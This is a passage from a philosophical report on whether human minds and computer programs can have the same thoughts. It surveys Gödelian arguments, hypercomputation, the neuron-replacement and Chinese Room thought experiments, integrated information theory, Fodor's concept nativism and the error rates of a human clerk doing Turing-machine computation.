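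Penrose considered such tables in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He replied that a computer might contain the right list by luck, but that the odds against this are enormous and the list would involve no understanding. Aaronson finds this reply unsatisfying because Penrose had promised a task that people can do and computers can't. If we have to look inside the computer to see whether it really understands, the argument no longer depends on the theory of what can be computed.

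A critic's other option is to argue that every program able to pass the test must be hopelessly inefficient, with none much better than the giant table. Then no computer that fits in the universe could simulate a person, even though a program that would do so exists mathematically. Aaronson thinks this position is at least coherent, but he knows of no compelling evidence for it.

If people could quickly solve problems that are intractable for computers, that would be one kind of evidence that brains do something computers can't. Many such problems belong to a class called NP, where a solution is easy to check but may be very hard to find. Breaking a large number into its prime factors is one of them. If people had a fast method for the hardest problems in NP, they could also factor enormous numbers, but they are much worse at factoring than computers.

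Aaronson leaves open the possibility that a task such as writing poetry is hard for computers in some way unrelated to NP. If so, there could be no efficient program even for recognizing great poetry, because otherwise writing it would be a problem in NP.

Nobody is likely to settle the matter by proof soon. Mathematicians haven't even proved that some problems in NP have no efficient solution, though nearly all of them believe it. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find. In that case, premise 2 would be true, but people might still never write an AGI.

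### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose claimed that mathematicians can do something computers can't. Their argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which applies to formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a machine can apply. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G(F) about numbers that is true if and only if F doesn't prove it. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial, then F can't prove G(F), and so G(F) is true.

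The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose some program generates exactly the arithmetical statements that a certain mathematician could come to accept as proved. These statements are then the theorems of a formal system F.
2. The mathematician is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. The mathematician can see that F is consistent.
4. If F is consistent, G(F) is true and F doesn't prove it.
5. The mathematician can therefore see that G(F) is true, and accepts a statement that the program never generates. This contradicts the first step, so there is no such program.

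Nobody disputes step 4, which is Gödel's theorem, but step 2 is open to dispute. Turing suggested that people might not be consistent, and mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that it led to a contradiction. If a mathematician's beliefs are inconsistent, the theorem puts no limit on a program that generates them.

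Lucas and Penrose accept that people make mistakes but, as Savelyev puts it, deny that they could be inconsistent at a fundamental level. It is hard to see how anyone could know this. Aaronson adds that this assumption makes the comparison with computers unfair. If we allow the computer occasional mistakes, as we do people, Gödel's theorem no longer counts against it.

Step 3 fails even for a mathematician who never makes mistakes. Savelyev illustrates this with an exchange between an experimenter and a subject who believes that everything he asserts is true. The experimenter gives him the full specification of a Turing machine T and says that T computes him. The subject reasons that T must be as reliable as he is, so the Gödel sentence for T must be true.

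The experimenter asks whether he will assert that sentence. He can't justify asserting it unless he knows that T computes him, and he has only the experimenter's word for that. If he asserts it anyway, he is making a claim without a basis and is less reliable than he thought. If he stays silent, he hasn't done anything that T couldn't do.

In his later version, Penrose tries to avoid this by asking the subject only for statements that are true on the assumption that T computes him. Savelyev thinks this comes closer but is still incomplete. To build a Gödel sentence from the assumption, you would have to express "T computes this person" within a formal system, which requires an exact mathematical definition of the person.

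Savelyev's own argument uses Turing machines directly instead of Gödel's theorem, and requires only one limited function of the subject to be free of error. Savelyev concludes that at least some person, as part of a simple physical setup, can't be both computable and error-free in the required sense. Freedom from error seems much easier to give up than computability, because people often make mistakes and no known physical process in the brain is uncomputable. Savelyev also grants that a machine might fool any given judge for any given length of time, which is consistent with the lookup table.

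People have Gödel-like blind spots too. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so. That doesn't make the rest of us a higher kind of mind than Lucas, just as seeing the truth of a machine's Gödel sentence doesn't make a mathematician a higher kind of mind than the machine.

### Computation beyond Turing machines

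Penrose expects the uncomputable ingredient to come from undiscovered physics. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that it acts in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. Others have looked for ways known physics might do what a Turing machine cannot.

The simplest design, the accelerating Turing machine, is purely imaginary. It takes one second for its first step, half a second for the next, a quarter for the third, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. To find out whether a program halts, it writes 0 in a special cell and runs the program, changing the 0 to a 1 only if the program stops. After two seconds the cell holds the right answer. But the 145th step would have to be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, a scale at which physicists don't trust their present theories.

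A relativistic computer gets a similar result from gravity. The computer runs at an ordinary speed while its user falls into a suitable black hole, where a finite time for the user can correspond to an infinite time for the computer. If the program halts, the computer sends the user a signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes István Németi and colleagues as saying that this doesn't conflict with accepted physics and that people might one day build such a computer. It would need to be able to run forever and have unlimited memory.

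Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the ordinary wave equation, which physicists already use, can turn a computable starting condition into uncomputable behaviour. Nobody knows whether such starting conditions can occur in nature. Aaronson says that physical laws would have to look radically different from the ones we believe in to allow uncomputable behaviour, unless we assume infinite precision, unlimited energy or something similarly ridiculous.

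None of this gives much reason to think that brains are uncomputable. Brains don't contain black holes, and noise would wipe out infinitely precise signals. These devices are a bigger problem for the other half of the same-range claim, that people can think whatever an artificial mind can. A mind that included a relativistic computer could settle questions that no amount of pencil-and-paper work could. It wouldn't count as an AGI here, but only because this report defines an AGI as a program. Deutsch could reply that people could use the device too, just as they use telescopes.

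The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann goes beyond Turing machines in a different way. He starts from the fact that minds interact with the world, change over time and have no fixed stopping point. He grants that at any moment a mind of finite size is equivalent to a finite machine that turns a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs. But he models the mind's development as an endless sequence of such machines, each keeping some of the states of the one before, and there need not be a program that can generate this sequence.

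He and Jan van Leeuwen proved that this model is equivalent to an interactive Turing machine that receives "advice", extra information that depends only on how much input the machine has read so far. The advice can be uncomputable, and then the machine can solve the halting problem.

For example, among Turing machines with five states and two symbols that start on a blank tape and eventually halt, the longest run is 47,176,870 steps, as an online collaboration proved in 2024. Anyone who knows this number can decide whether a five-state, two-symbol machine halts on a blank tape by running it for that many steps and checking whether it has stopped. Good advice would supply the corresponding number for every size of machine.

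This model has infinitely many levels of intelligence above the human one, each with more advice than the last, but Wiedermann uses the model to argue against superintelligence. The proof shows only that helpful advice exists, and there is no known systematic way of getting it. More computing power won't help, because the longest running times grow faster than any computable function. One six-state machine runs for more than 10²⁸⁷⁹ steps before it halts. He concludes that artificial minds will be faster and more reliable than ours but won't solve kinds of problems that we can't solve in principle, which is close to the same-range claim.

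Wiedermann's case for the extra power is weak. That power comes entirely from allowing the advice to be uncomputable, and whether a mind ever gets such advice from the world is the original question about physics. The conclusion holds without the extra power, though, because if neither people nor machines can get uncomputable advice, both are left with ordinary computation.

### Complex systems and prediction

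Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that the brain's complexity makes artificial general intelligence impossible. According to Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, they reason that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system, and they claim that no such model of a complex system is possible.

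They give several reasons why complex systems are hard to model. Averaging a complex system's behaviour over time and space loses information, and what the system does next depends on more than its last step or two. For language, they add, there is no distribution of examples from which anyone could draw adequate training data.

Rapaport, who has worked in AI for decades, replies that they have shown at most that AGI is impossible with current mathematics. They write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". To prove AGI impossible, they would have to show that no other type could exist, and they don't try. He also notes that a textbook they cite on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic. Recent experience counts against their claims about language, since programs trained on ordinary text now hold long conversations on almost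 any subject, though this doesn't make the programs AGIs.

The argument also conflates prediction with simulation. You can run a program one step at a time without being able to tell whether it will ever halt. Toby Cubitt and colleagues similarly proved that no general method can determine whether certain idealized quantum materials have a gap between their lowest energy level and the next, because the halting problem can be encoded in the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a computer might still be able to simulate such a system, even though some questions about it have no computable answer.

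A simulated brain likewise would only have to produce the kind of thing a person might say, not predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday. The distant past can affect what a brain does now only through traces it has left in the brain or its surroundings. A simulation of the brain's complete current state would include the traces in the brain and receive the rest as input, so the brain's dependence on its past isn't a problem either.

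Rapaport's other main objection is that AGI doesn't require a copy of a brain. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means going through the same steps, from simulating it, which only means producing the same outputs from the same inputs. There is also no generic human brain to emulate. Human abilities cover a wide range, so a program would only have to fall somewhere within it, and could make mistakes, as people do.

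This is a good defence of AGI but only a partial defence of premise 2. A program that reached human-level ability by its own methods would show that a computer can do what people do, but not that a computer can go through the same steps as a human mind. If having a human thought depends on those steps, the program might never have one.

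## Whether running the computation is enough for having the thought

If a program goes through every step a human brain goes through, then according to premise 3, any machine that runs it has that brain's thoughts. The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, states the view more exactly as the claim that, for some class of abstract machines, any physical system that implements one of them has a mind. On this view, the materials make no difference, so silicon chips would do as well as neurons.

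John Searle, the best-known critic of this view, grants that a computer could simulate a brain. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he compares this to simulating the weather or the New York stock market. But a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. Computationalists reply that a simulated calculator really does add. The two sides disagree about whether a simulation of thinking is itself thinking, as a simulation of addition is addition.

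### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best argument for computationalism is a thought experiment in which a conscious brain is changed very gradually. Deutsch used a short version in his conversation with Pinker. Chalmers (1995) gives the fullest version in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, where "qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.

Chalmers begins with a system's functional organization, which consists of its components, the states each can be in, and how each one's next state depends on the others and on the inputs. Suppose a silicon robot had the same organization as a person, neuron for neuron, but no experience. Surgeons could turn the person into the robot by replacing the neurons one at a time, each with a chip that receives and sends the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron did. The person's behaviour would never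 change, because every part would go on doing the same job.

If the robot isn't conscious, experience must disappear at some point as the neurons are replaced. If it disappears all at once, a single neuron makes the difference between full experience and none, and swapping that neuron and its replacement back and forth would switch experience on and off. No known law of nature works like that. If experience fades instead, someone partway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would have only faint experiences. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, but he sees only pale pink and feels only a twinge. He is awake and rational, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences and can't find out. Chalmers thinks both outcomes are so implausible that the robot must be conscious. He accepts that Joe is logically possible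 and doesn't call the argument a proof, claiming only that our world doesn't work that way.

In Deutsch's example from his interview with Patel, a person born without the brain part for love receives a device in its place, so a part is added rather than replaced. Love may consist in how the rest of the brain responds to signals from that part. In that case the device is like a cochlear implant, which sends electrical signals to the auditory nerve so that its user can hear, and the example doesn't need premise 3. Alternatively, some of the feeling may occur inside the missing part. The patient would then sincerely report love, but computationalists and their critics would disagree about whether the feeling was complete. Deutsch infers directly from the device being indistinguishable that the patient feels love. Chalmers's argument supports that step, because a patient who was wrong about being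 in love would be in the same position as Joe.

Ned Block, a philosopher who has criticized computationalism since the 1970s, objects that Joe isn't functioning normally, because his ability to observe his own experience fails completely. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because his parts do the same jobs as a normal person's, but that assumes only those jobs matter.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, looks for a way to avoid both of Chalmers's outcomes. Suppose that seeing the game is a certain brain-wide pattern of activity in neural tissue, in the way that water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. The chips preserve the pattern, so Joe never has a paler experience. But it becomes less clear that the pattern counts as brain activity, because no exact number of chips turns a brain into something else. The claim that Joe has the original experience is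 true at first, then neither definitely true nor definitely false, and finally false. Joe is therefore never wrong about a faded experience, and replacing a single neuron never makes his experience disappear.

This defends a biological theory of consciousness against Chalmers's argument, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt one. It also implies that for someone halfway through the replacement, there would be no fact about whether their headache hurt. Many people find it hard to believe that pain could be vague in that way.

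### The Chinese Room

Searle's own argument is older and is mostly about meaning. He wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. The story never mentions whether he ate the hamburger, but a person who is asked will say no. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, and some researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories.

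Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. Rules in English tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, and he recognizes the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is running the program, but he doesn't understand a word. The argument he draws from this has three premises and a conclusion:

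1. A program is purely formal. It specifies what to do with symbols according to their shapes.
2. Minds have contents, since thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their shapes isn't enough to give them content.
4. So running a program isn't enough for having a mind.

The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The first premise, that programs are purely formal, is more questionable than it looks, because a running program is also a physical process. Aaronson recalls that Chalmers parodied this kind of reasoning with a mock proof that a cake recipe can never produce crumbliness, since a recipe is only symbols.

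The most popular objection is the systems reply. It holds that Searle in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He thinks this refutes the reply, because the whole system would then be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

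But a system can have abilities that the system containing it lacks. A modern laptop can emulate an old games console, and the emulated console can run games that the laptop's own operating system can't. In a later version of the story, from course notes in the MIT Open Learning Library, someone asks the room for its favourite colour, and it answers that its favourite is blue but it also likes green. Searle doesn't know that he has been asked about colours, and his own favourite might be red. If the room kept giving consistent answers about its tastes and memories, it would be natural to attribute those tastes and memories to someone other than Searle.

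Searle is more convincing when he says that the systems reply assumes what it should prove. Good answers alone don't show that the system understands, and if every information-processing system understood something, his stomach would too. The systems reply therefore blocks his argument but doesn't show that the system understands Chinese.

In another objection, the program simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes and has the man open and close valves. He says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the order in which neurons fire but not their power to produce thought. He accepts that machines can think, and he says brains are such machines. He considers it an empirical question whether some other chemistry could produce thought, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. But he doesn't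 identify the power that neurons have and pipes lack, so it is hard to know what Chalmers's chips would be missing. According to Aaronson, Searle has said that if his best friend turned out to be controlled by a microchip, he would conclude that the friend had never been a person.

### Whether a table of replies would think

Block imagined a computer that would pass an hour-long Turing test by looking up its replies in a table of every possible conversation of that length. He concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence belonged to the programmers who had chosen the replies. He took this to show that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

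Computationalists can accept that, because their claim is about running the right program, and a table is a different program from a mind. Two programs can differ greatly even when they give the same answers. A table that adds one to every number of up to 300 binary digits needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows. The adding machine described earlier needs six rules, because it uses the structure of the problem, and nothing in the table corresponds to its carrying state, q₂.

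Critics of Searle apply this to conversation. They say his room encourages us to picture something as simple as a lookup table. If a program can talk about anything and is still small enough to fit in a computer, they argue, the only explanation is that it contains representations of concepts and can reason and learn. Aaronson finds this fascinating because it would make efficiency matter to having a mind. A compact program would be conscious because it was compact, while a table with identical behaviour would not be conscious. He is reluctant to say whether he believes this. Searle could reply that q₂ means "carry" only to the people who designed the machine. Compactness is good evidence that a program has internal structure, but it doesn't show that the structure means anything to the program.

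McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that programmers often speed up software by calculating results in advance and storing them. If someone had a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic process could turn it into a table without anyone inventing the replies. Block could then no longer credit the table's apparent intelligence to its programmers. McDermott concludes that we should attribute to the table whatever mental states we attribute to the original program, with "just a shorter lifespan", since the table runs out after an hour.

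That goes too far if the steps matter, because storing an answer removes the steps that led to it. If there was any thinking, it took place while the table was being filled in, and consulting the table afterwards only retrieves the stored answers.

### Whether a rock runs every program

Premise 3 assumes there is a fact about which programs a physical object is running. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. Chalmers goes through the proof step by step.

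Outside influences such as gravity and radiation keep changing, so a rock is never in exactly the same total state twice. Its states during the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 can be labelled s₁ to s₇. If "a" is defined as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "b" as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆, then the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The same method works for any sequence of states, including those of a program that simulates a brain. Searle likewise claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in its moving molecules matched the program's structure.

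If this is right, computationalism implies that rocks have minds. Chalmers replies that Putnam matched only a single run, and that an object implements a machine only if it would also behave correctly in circumstances that don't arise. If a truck had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that Putnam never defined. Similarly, the adding machine didn't use rule 6 when it ran on 1011, but a device without that rule would be a different machine, because it would get 111 wrong.

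Chalmers then shows that these conditions are still too easy to meet. Many objects contain a clock, meaning a part that reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, meaning a part that stays in whatever position you put it. Each position of the dial gives a separate series of states, which we can match to a separate run of the automaton. Under these conditions, any object with both parts implements every finite automaton that takes no input.

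His solution is to require more internal structure. *Causal Topology* (2019), a blog post about his theory, describes the machines he uses, combinatorial-state automata, whose states have several components. They can compute only what ordinary finite automata can. But an object implements one only if each component has its own physical part and the parts affect one another as the rules require. With 300 components that can each be on or off, the object has to respond correctly to every possible combination. A chip can be designed to do this, but we have no reason to expect that a rock would.

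Defenders of Putnam have turned the neuron argument against this solution. Suppose a conscious robot's input is known in advance, and the parts of its program that this run won't use are deleted one at a time. The deletions change nothing that happens inside the robot during the run. But on Chalmers's conditions it eventually stops implementing the original program, so its experience could fade. This is awkward for a computational theory of experience, since whether a headache hurts seems to depend only on what is happening now. It is much less awkward for a computational theory of understanding, because understanding is an ability, and a student who could answer only the questions that happened to be on the exam wouldn't have it.

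Searle expected someone to find a stricter definition that excludes his wall, but he thinks the deeper problem is that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 0 or a 1. He is right that physics doesn't fix the labels. A gate that puts out 7 volts when both inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise, computes "and" if 7 volts stands for 1 and 4 volts for 0. If we swap the labels, it computes "or". But no choice of labels changes how the gate's output voltage depends on its input voltages, and Chalmers's conditions concern only that dependence.

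Aaronson's answer, which doesn't rely on hypothetical circumstances, is to ask how we would use Niagara Falls to choose a chess move. We would have to translate the position on the board into a starting state of the water, let it fall, and translate the final state back into a move. A suitable translation exists, but to write it down we would have to work out the good moves ourselves. He conjectures that any chess program that uses a waterfall could play just as well without it, in about the same time and memory. With a real chess computer, the translation is trivial and the same for every position. So he wants any claim that two computations are equivalent to come with a translation between them that is too simple to solve either problem by itself.

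### What a thought is about

Even when we know which program is running, we may not know what it is about. An adding machine adds one to eleven by the same steps whether the numbers refer to sheep or coins.

Putnam's 1975 Twin Earth thought experiment makes the same point about people. It describes a planet exactly like ours, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anyone could tell the two apart, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth each look at a glass and think "that's water". If we ignore the water in their bodies, their brains are doing exactly the same thing, but the man on Earth is thinking about H₂O and his double is thinking about XYZ. If the double came to Earth and had the same thought about a glass of our water, he would be wrong. So what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and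 history.

Some computationalists respond by dividing content into two parts. The computation fixes the part that guides reasoning and behaviour, such as that the stuff is wet and safe to drink, and the men share this part. Their surroundings fix the rest. Other computationalists add the surroundings to the theory, as in the robot reply to the Chinese Room, which puts the program in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle points out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that thinking isn't only symbol manipulation. He also argues that if he sat inside the robot following the rules, some of his symbols would come from the camera and he still wouldn't know what they meant. This second argument has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, but he is right about the concession. Premise 3 should be that running the right computation is enough if it has the right connections to the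 world.

This amendment barely weakens the same-range claim, because people and AGIs would live on the same planet, could examine the same water, and could be connected to each other's instruments. It matters even less for mathematics, because what a triangle is doesn't vary from one environment to another.

### What a thought feels like

Theories that tie consciousness to something physical are a greater threat to the idea that running the computation is enough. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, measures how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole. Roughly, you look for the way of cutting the system in two that makes the least difference to how its present state constrains its past and future states. In the theory, the size of that difference, written Φ, indicates how conscious the system is. If signals pass through the system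 in only one direction, some cut makes no difference, so Φ is zero.

The calculation uses the physical parts of the machine, such as its transistors, and ignores the variables in its program. Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues applied the theory to a small network of logic gates and to a simple computer that simulated it perfectly. They found that the network formed an integrated whole but the computer did not, whatever program it ran. On this theory, replacing each neuron with a suitable chip might preserve a person's experience, but simulating the chips on a laptop would not. Chalmers's argument doesn't immediately rule this out, because the surgeons in it build a brain out of chips rather than simulate one in a program. To extend the argument to the laptop, a computationalist has to add that each simulated neuron has its own place in memory, and that these places affect one another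 in the same pattern as the neurons do, though only through the processor.

Critics of the theory point out that, for any limited period, you can replace a network that has loops with one that has none by using a separate copy of every part for each moment. The new network gives the same outputs, including the same reports about experience, but its Φ is zero. Adrien Doerig and colleagues concluded in 2019 that no experiment could show that only the original was conscious. Computationalists who deny that the lookup table thinks can't easily use this argument, because they already believe that two systems with the same outputs can differ mentally. A more damaging problem for the theory is that a large, regular grid of simple gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepts that such a grid would be conscious, but few other people do.

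Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive, a view called biological naturalism. Computers are designed so that the same software can run on different hardware, but in a brain there is no clear line between the two. Neurons change physically as they work, respond to chemicals and electric fields, and have to keep themselves alive. Seth also holds that the brain's most basic task is to predict and regulate the state of the body, and that emotion and the sense of self arise from this. His doubts are mainly about ordinary digital computers, and he allows that brain-like chips or analog devices might be conscious.

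In his essay *The Mythology of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth disputes the first step of the neuron argument. He argues that a perfect replacement for a neuron would need a metabolism, because some neurons apparently fire partly to clear their own metabolic waste. Mogensen also leaves open whether silicon could play exactly the same role as neural tissue. But a chip only has to fire when the neuron would have fired. It can do that by modelling the neuron's metabolism, however hard that might be in practice, without producing any waste that needs clearing.

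The replacement can also run in the opposite direction. We can start with an analog machine of the kind Seth allows might be conscious, and replace its parts one by one with digital parts that match them to within the noise. The machine's behaviour doesn't change, so if its experience fades, its case is the same as Joe's. If Seth insists that continuous change matters in itself, even when it makes no difference to anything the system does, then no report or behaviour could count as evidence for his view over its rivals. Every conscious being we know of is alive, but that isn't much evidence either, because they also all evolved on one planet.

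### Which kinds of "same thought" are at risk

None of these objections affects the claim that two minds can have the same outputs. Searle's room and Block's table are interesting because their answers are perfect. Putnam's rock is a problem for the claim that two minds can follow the same procedure, since "same procedure" would mean nothing if every object followed every procedure. Chalmers's conditions and Aaronson's test make the phrase meaningful again, and in that sense the table and the mind it copies follow different procedures.

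The Chinese Room and Twin Earth arguments concern content, or what a thought is about. Putnam's Twin Earth shows that a program alone can't determine all of a thought's content, but Searle's Chinese Room doesn't show that a program must lack content. Integrated information theory and biological naturalism concern only experience. If either is true, a computer could still prove Pappus's theorem by the steps he used, and its proof could still be about triangles, but the computer might have no experience of proving it.

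Most of these objections, if correct, would mean that machines can't have certain thoughts, but people could still think whatever an AGI can. Integrated information theory is the exception. If it is right that experience depends on physical structure, a machine built unlike any brain could have experiences that no emulation would reproduce. A person could share them only by rebuilding part of their brain to have the machine's structure, and extra speed and memory wouldn't help.

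## Whether human minds are universal machines

Premise 4, that human minds are universal machines, goes back to Turing's 1936 paper, which describes a human clerk working with pencil and paper. Turing used the clerk's limits to argue that a machine can do whatever the clerk can. Premise 4 depends on the converse, that the clerk can do whatever a machine can.

A literate person with enough paper and time is a universal machine in the ordinary sense. Rogozhin's universal machine has 22 rules, and anyone who can look up a row in a table can follow them. Given a description of another machine, this person can use the rules to emulate it. It is less clear how much of this universality is due to the person, and what it has to do with thinking.

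### Fodor on what learning can add

In *The end of radical concept nativism*, the psychologists Joshua Rule and Steven Piantadosi defend the stronger claim that there is no theoretical limit on the computations a human mind can contain. They count beliefs, motor skills, emotions and ways of learning among these computations, as well as rules that people consciously follow. They were replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued in 1975 that learning can never increase what a mind can express.

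Fodor had in mind experiments in which people learn a made-up word from examples. Suppose a "dax" is anything small or red. To learn this, he reasoned, you have to guess the meaning and test your guess, and you can't make the guess unless you can already think "small or red". You learn only which of the thoughts already available to you goes with the word. If a concept can't be built from those you have, you can't form the guess, so you can't learn it. Similarly, nothing you write in Python will let Python express something it couldn't express before.

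In 1981 Fodor added that nearly all concepts expressed by a single word are basic, because attempts to define them in simpler terms kept failing. This would imply that people are born with the concept of a carburetor and only need some experience to trigger it. He admitted that he wasn't convinced of this, but by 2008 he had gone further and denied that anyone can learn any concept.

If Fodor was right about learning, the claim that human and artificial minds can think the same range of thoughts depends on the concepts people start with. If our basic concepts were too weak to express something that an AGI thinks, no amount of study would let us think it, and we would be in the position that Rees fears. Rule and Piantadosi agree that some systems are limited in this way. A simple logic, for example, can express more after someone adds a word for "all", but they deny that human minds have this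 kind of limit.

### No expressive power left to gain

If the Church–Turing thesis is true, a universal system can express every computation, so no addition can extend its range. If the mind is a computation, concepts are computations too, and a universal mind can express all of them. Rule and Piantadosi conclude that for people "there is no expressive power left to gain". A concept that was basic for an AGI would be a compound for us, but we could still build it.

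They explain the failed definitions in the same way. A letter stored on a computer is made of bits, not simpler letters. Concepts may likewise consist of simpler computations that aren't themselves concepts and have no names. That would explain why nobody can satisfactorily define "paint" in English, although children learn what it means.

They note that Turing modelled his machines on people, and they rely on the earlier argument that nobody could use or reason about universal systems without being universal. That argument is too strong. Nobody has ever run more than a finite stretch of any computation, and a machine with fixed memory could run the same stretch. Reasoning about universal machines doesn't require being one either. The proof that no program solves the halting problem covers every possible program, but it is short, and a program with modest memory could check it line by line.

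The evidence shows that people can follow the rules of a universal system, using paper when they need it. Rule and Piantadosi explicitly make a stronger claim, about every computation that the mind itself might contain. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but skill at programming doesn't prove it.

They also concede that real people have limited time and memory, which restricts what they can express. Fodor had dismissed such limits as theoretically uninteresting, but Rule and Piantadosi think the limits explain how people really do learn new concepts. They imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't directly form a concept that requires six. But it can combine three of the six and name the result, do the same with the other three, and then combine the two names. Psychologists call this chunking. Names can also stand for combinations of other names, so four layers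 of them can cover 5⁴ = 625 basic symbols, although the mind never combines more than five at a time.

Chunking only helps if you make the right chunks, and universality doesn't tell you which those are. Rule and Piantadosi illustrate the gap with word processors. Any word processor can produce the text of *The Hobbit* if you type it in, which by their estimate means supplying about 587,000 bits of information. If the program has 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, you only have to supply the order, which takes about 57 bits. With a button for each of the book's 4,850 or so sentences, the order takes about 52,000 bits. (They give 36,316, which comes from using natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2.)

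All of these programs can express the same texts, but they differ in how much of *The Hobbit* they already contain. Rule and Piantadosi propose measuring how far a mind possesses a concept in the same way, by taking the total information in the concept and subtracting what the mind must get from outside. By this measure, a universal mind may possess almost nothing of an idea that it can express. The result can even be negative. People tend to think of time and space as Newton did, so they may need more information to learn relativity than it takes to state the theory.

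### Whether the paper supplies the universality

The clerk is universal only with paper, but universality belongs to the combination of the two. Paper computes nothing by itself, and neither does a rule table without a tape. An AGI with fixed memory also needs external storage to be universal, so the clerk's need for paper doesn't put people at a disadvantage.

The clerk contributes little to the computation. The clerk finds a row in a table, writes a symbol and moves one square along, while everything specific to the task is on the paper. Almost anything that can reliably do these steps would make an equally good clerk.

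### Fatigue and mistakes

Turing's machines never make mistakes, but people do. Suppose the clerk gets one step in 1,000 wrong, at random, and a single mistake spoils the result. The chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a mistake is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005

or about 0.005 per cent. The clerk can do much better by working out each step three times independently and accepting the majority answer. A step then goes wrong only if at least two of the three tries are wrong. With p = 0.001, the probability of that is

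3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

and the chance of completing all 10,000 steps correctly rises to about 97 per cent, for three times the work. Over a million steps, three tries would succeed only about 5 per cent of the time, but five tries would succeed about 99 per cent of the time. The number of tries needed grows only with the logarithm of the length of the computation.

This assumes that the clerk never makes a mistake when comparing the answers. If one comparison in 1,000 also goes wrong, most of the benefit disappears. Three clerks, each with their own copy of the work, can solve this problem. At every step, each clerk looks at all three copies, takes the majority version and works out the next step from it. A mistake then spoils only one copy, and the next round repairs it. Even if each clerk makes a mistake in two rounds out of 1,000, the three will complete 10,000 steps correctly about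 89 per cent of the time.

The assumption that mistakes are independent is more doubtful. A clerk who has misunderstood a rule will apply it wrongly all three times, and so will colleagues who learned it from the same bad teacher. Voting can't fix such shared errors, although checking the work by a different method might. Fatigue is easier to deal with, since a tired clerk can hand over to someone else.

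### Whether anyone can reprogram a brain

A universal Turing machine runs new programs by reading them from its tape, and its own rule table never changes. A person can likewise follow new instructions from a page without anyone erasing what they already know. So the fact that a person can't be wiped and reprogrammed like a computer doesn't show that brains are unlike universal machines.

Rule and Piantadosi recall that Turing addressed a similar puzzle in 1950. He asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react to anything. His answer was that the rules that change are "of a rather less pretentious kind". These learned rules are temporary and can be replaced, while the underlying rules stay fixed.

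Deutsch regards learning as a way of being programmed. In Patel's interview he mentioned relatives who had to migrate to a very alien place, where they soon spoke languages they had never wanted to learn. This shows that people can take in large new programs as adults, but not that learning can install every program. The chip in Deutsch's washing machine is universal, but you can't use the buttons on the front to make it play chess. Neurons might similarly be capable of any computation, while reading, practice and the other ordinary ways of learning can install only some programs. With pencil and paper, people can follow the rules of a program they can't learn, but that doesn't make it part of their mind in the way that their native language is.

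### An ape with a human mind

Another objection is that people are universal machines, but this means little because so many other things are too. Deutsch's guess about apes lends this some support. He told Patel that an ape has much less memory than a person and lacks our specialized modules, but that people never use all of theirs. During the interview, for example, he wasn't using his knowledge of how to drive or play the piano.

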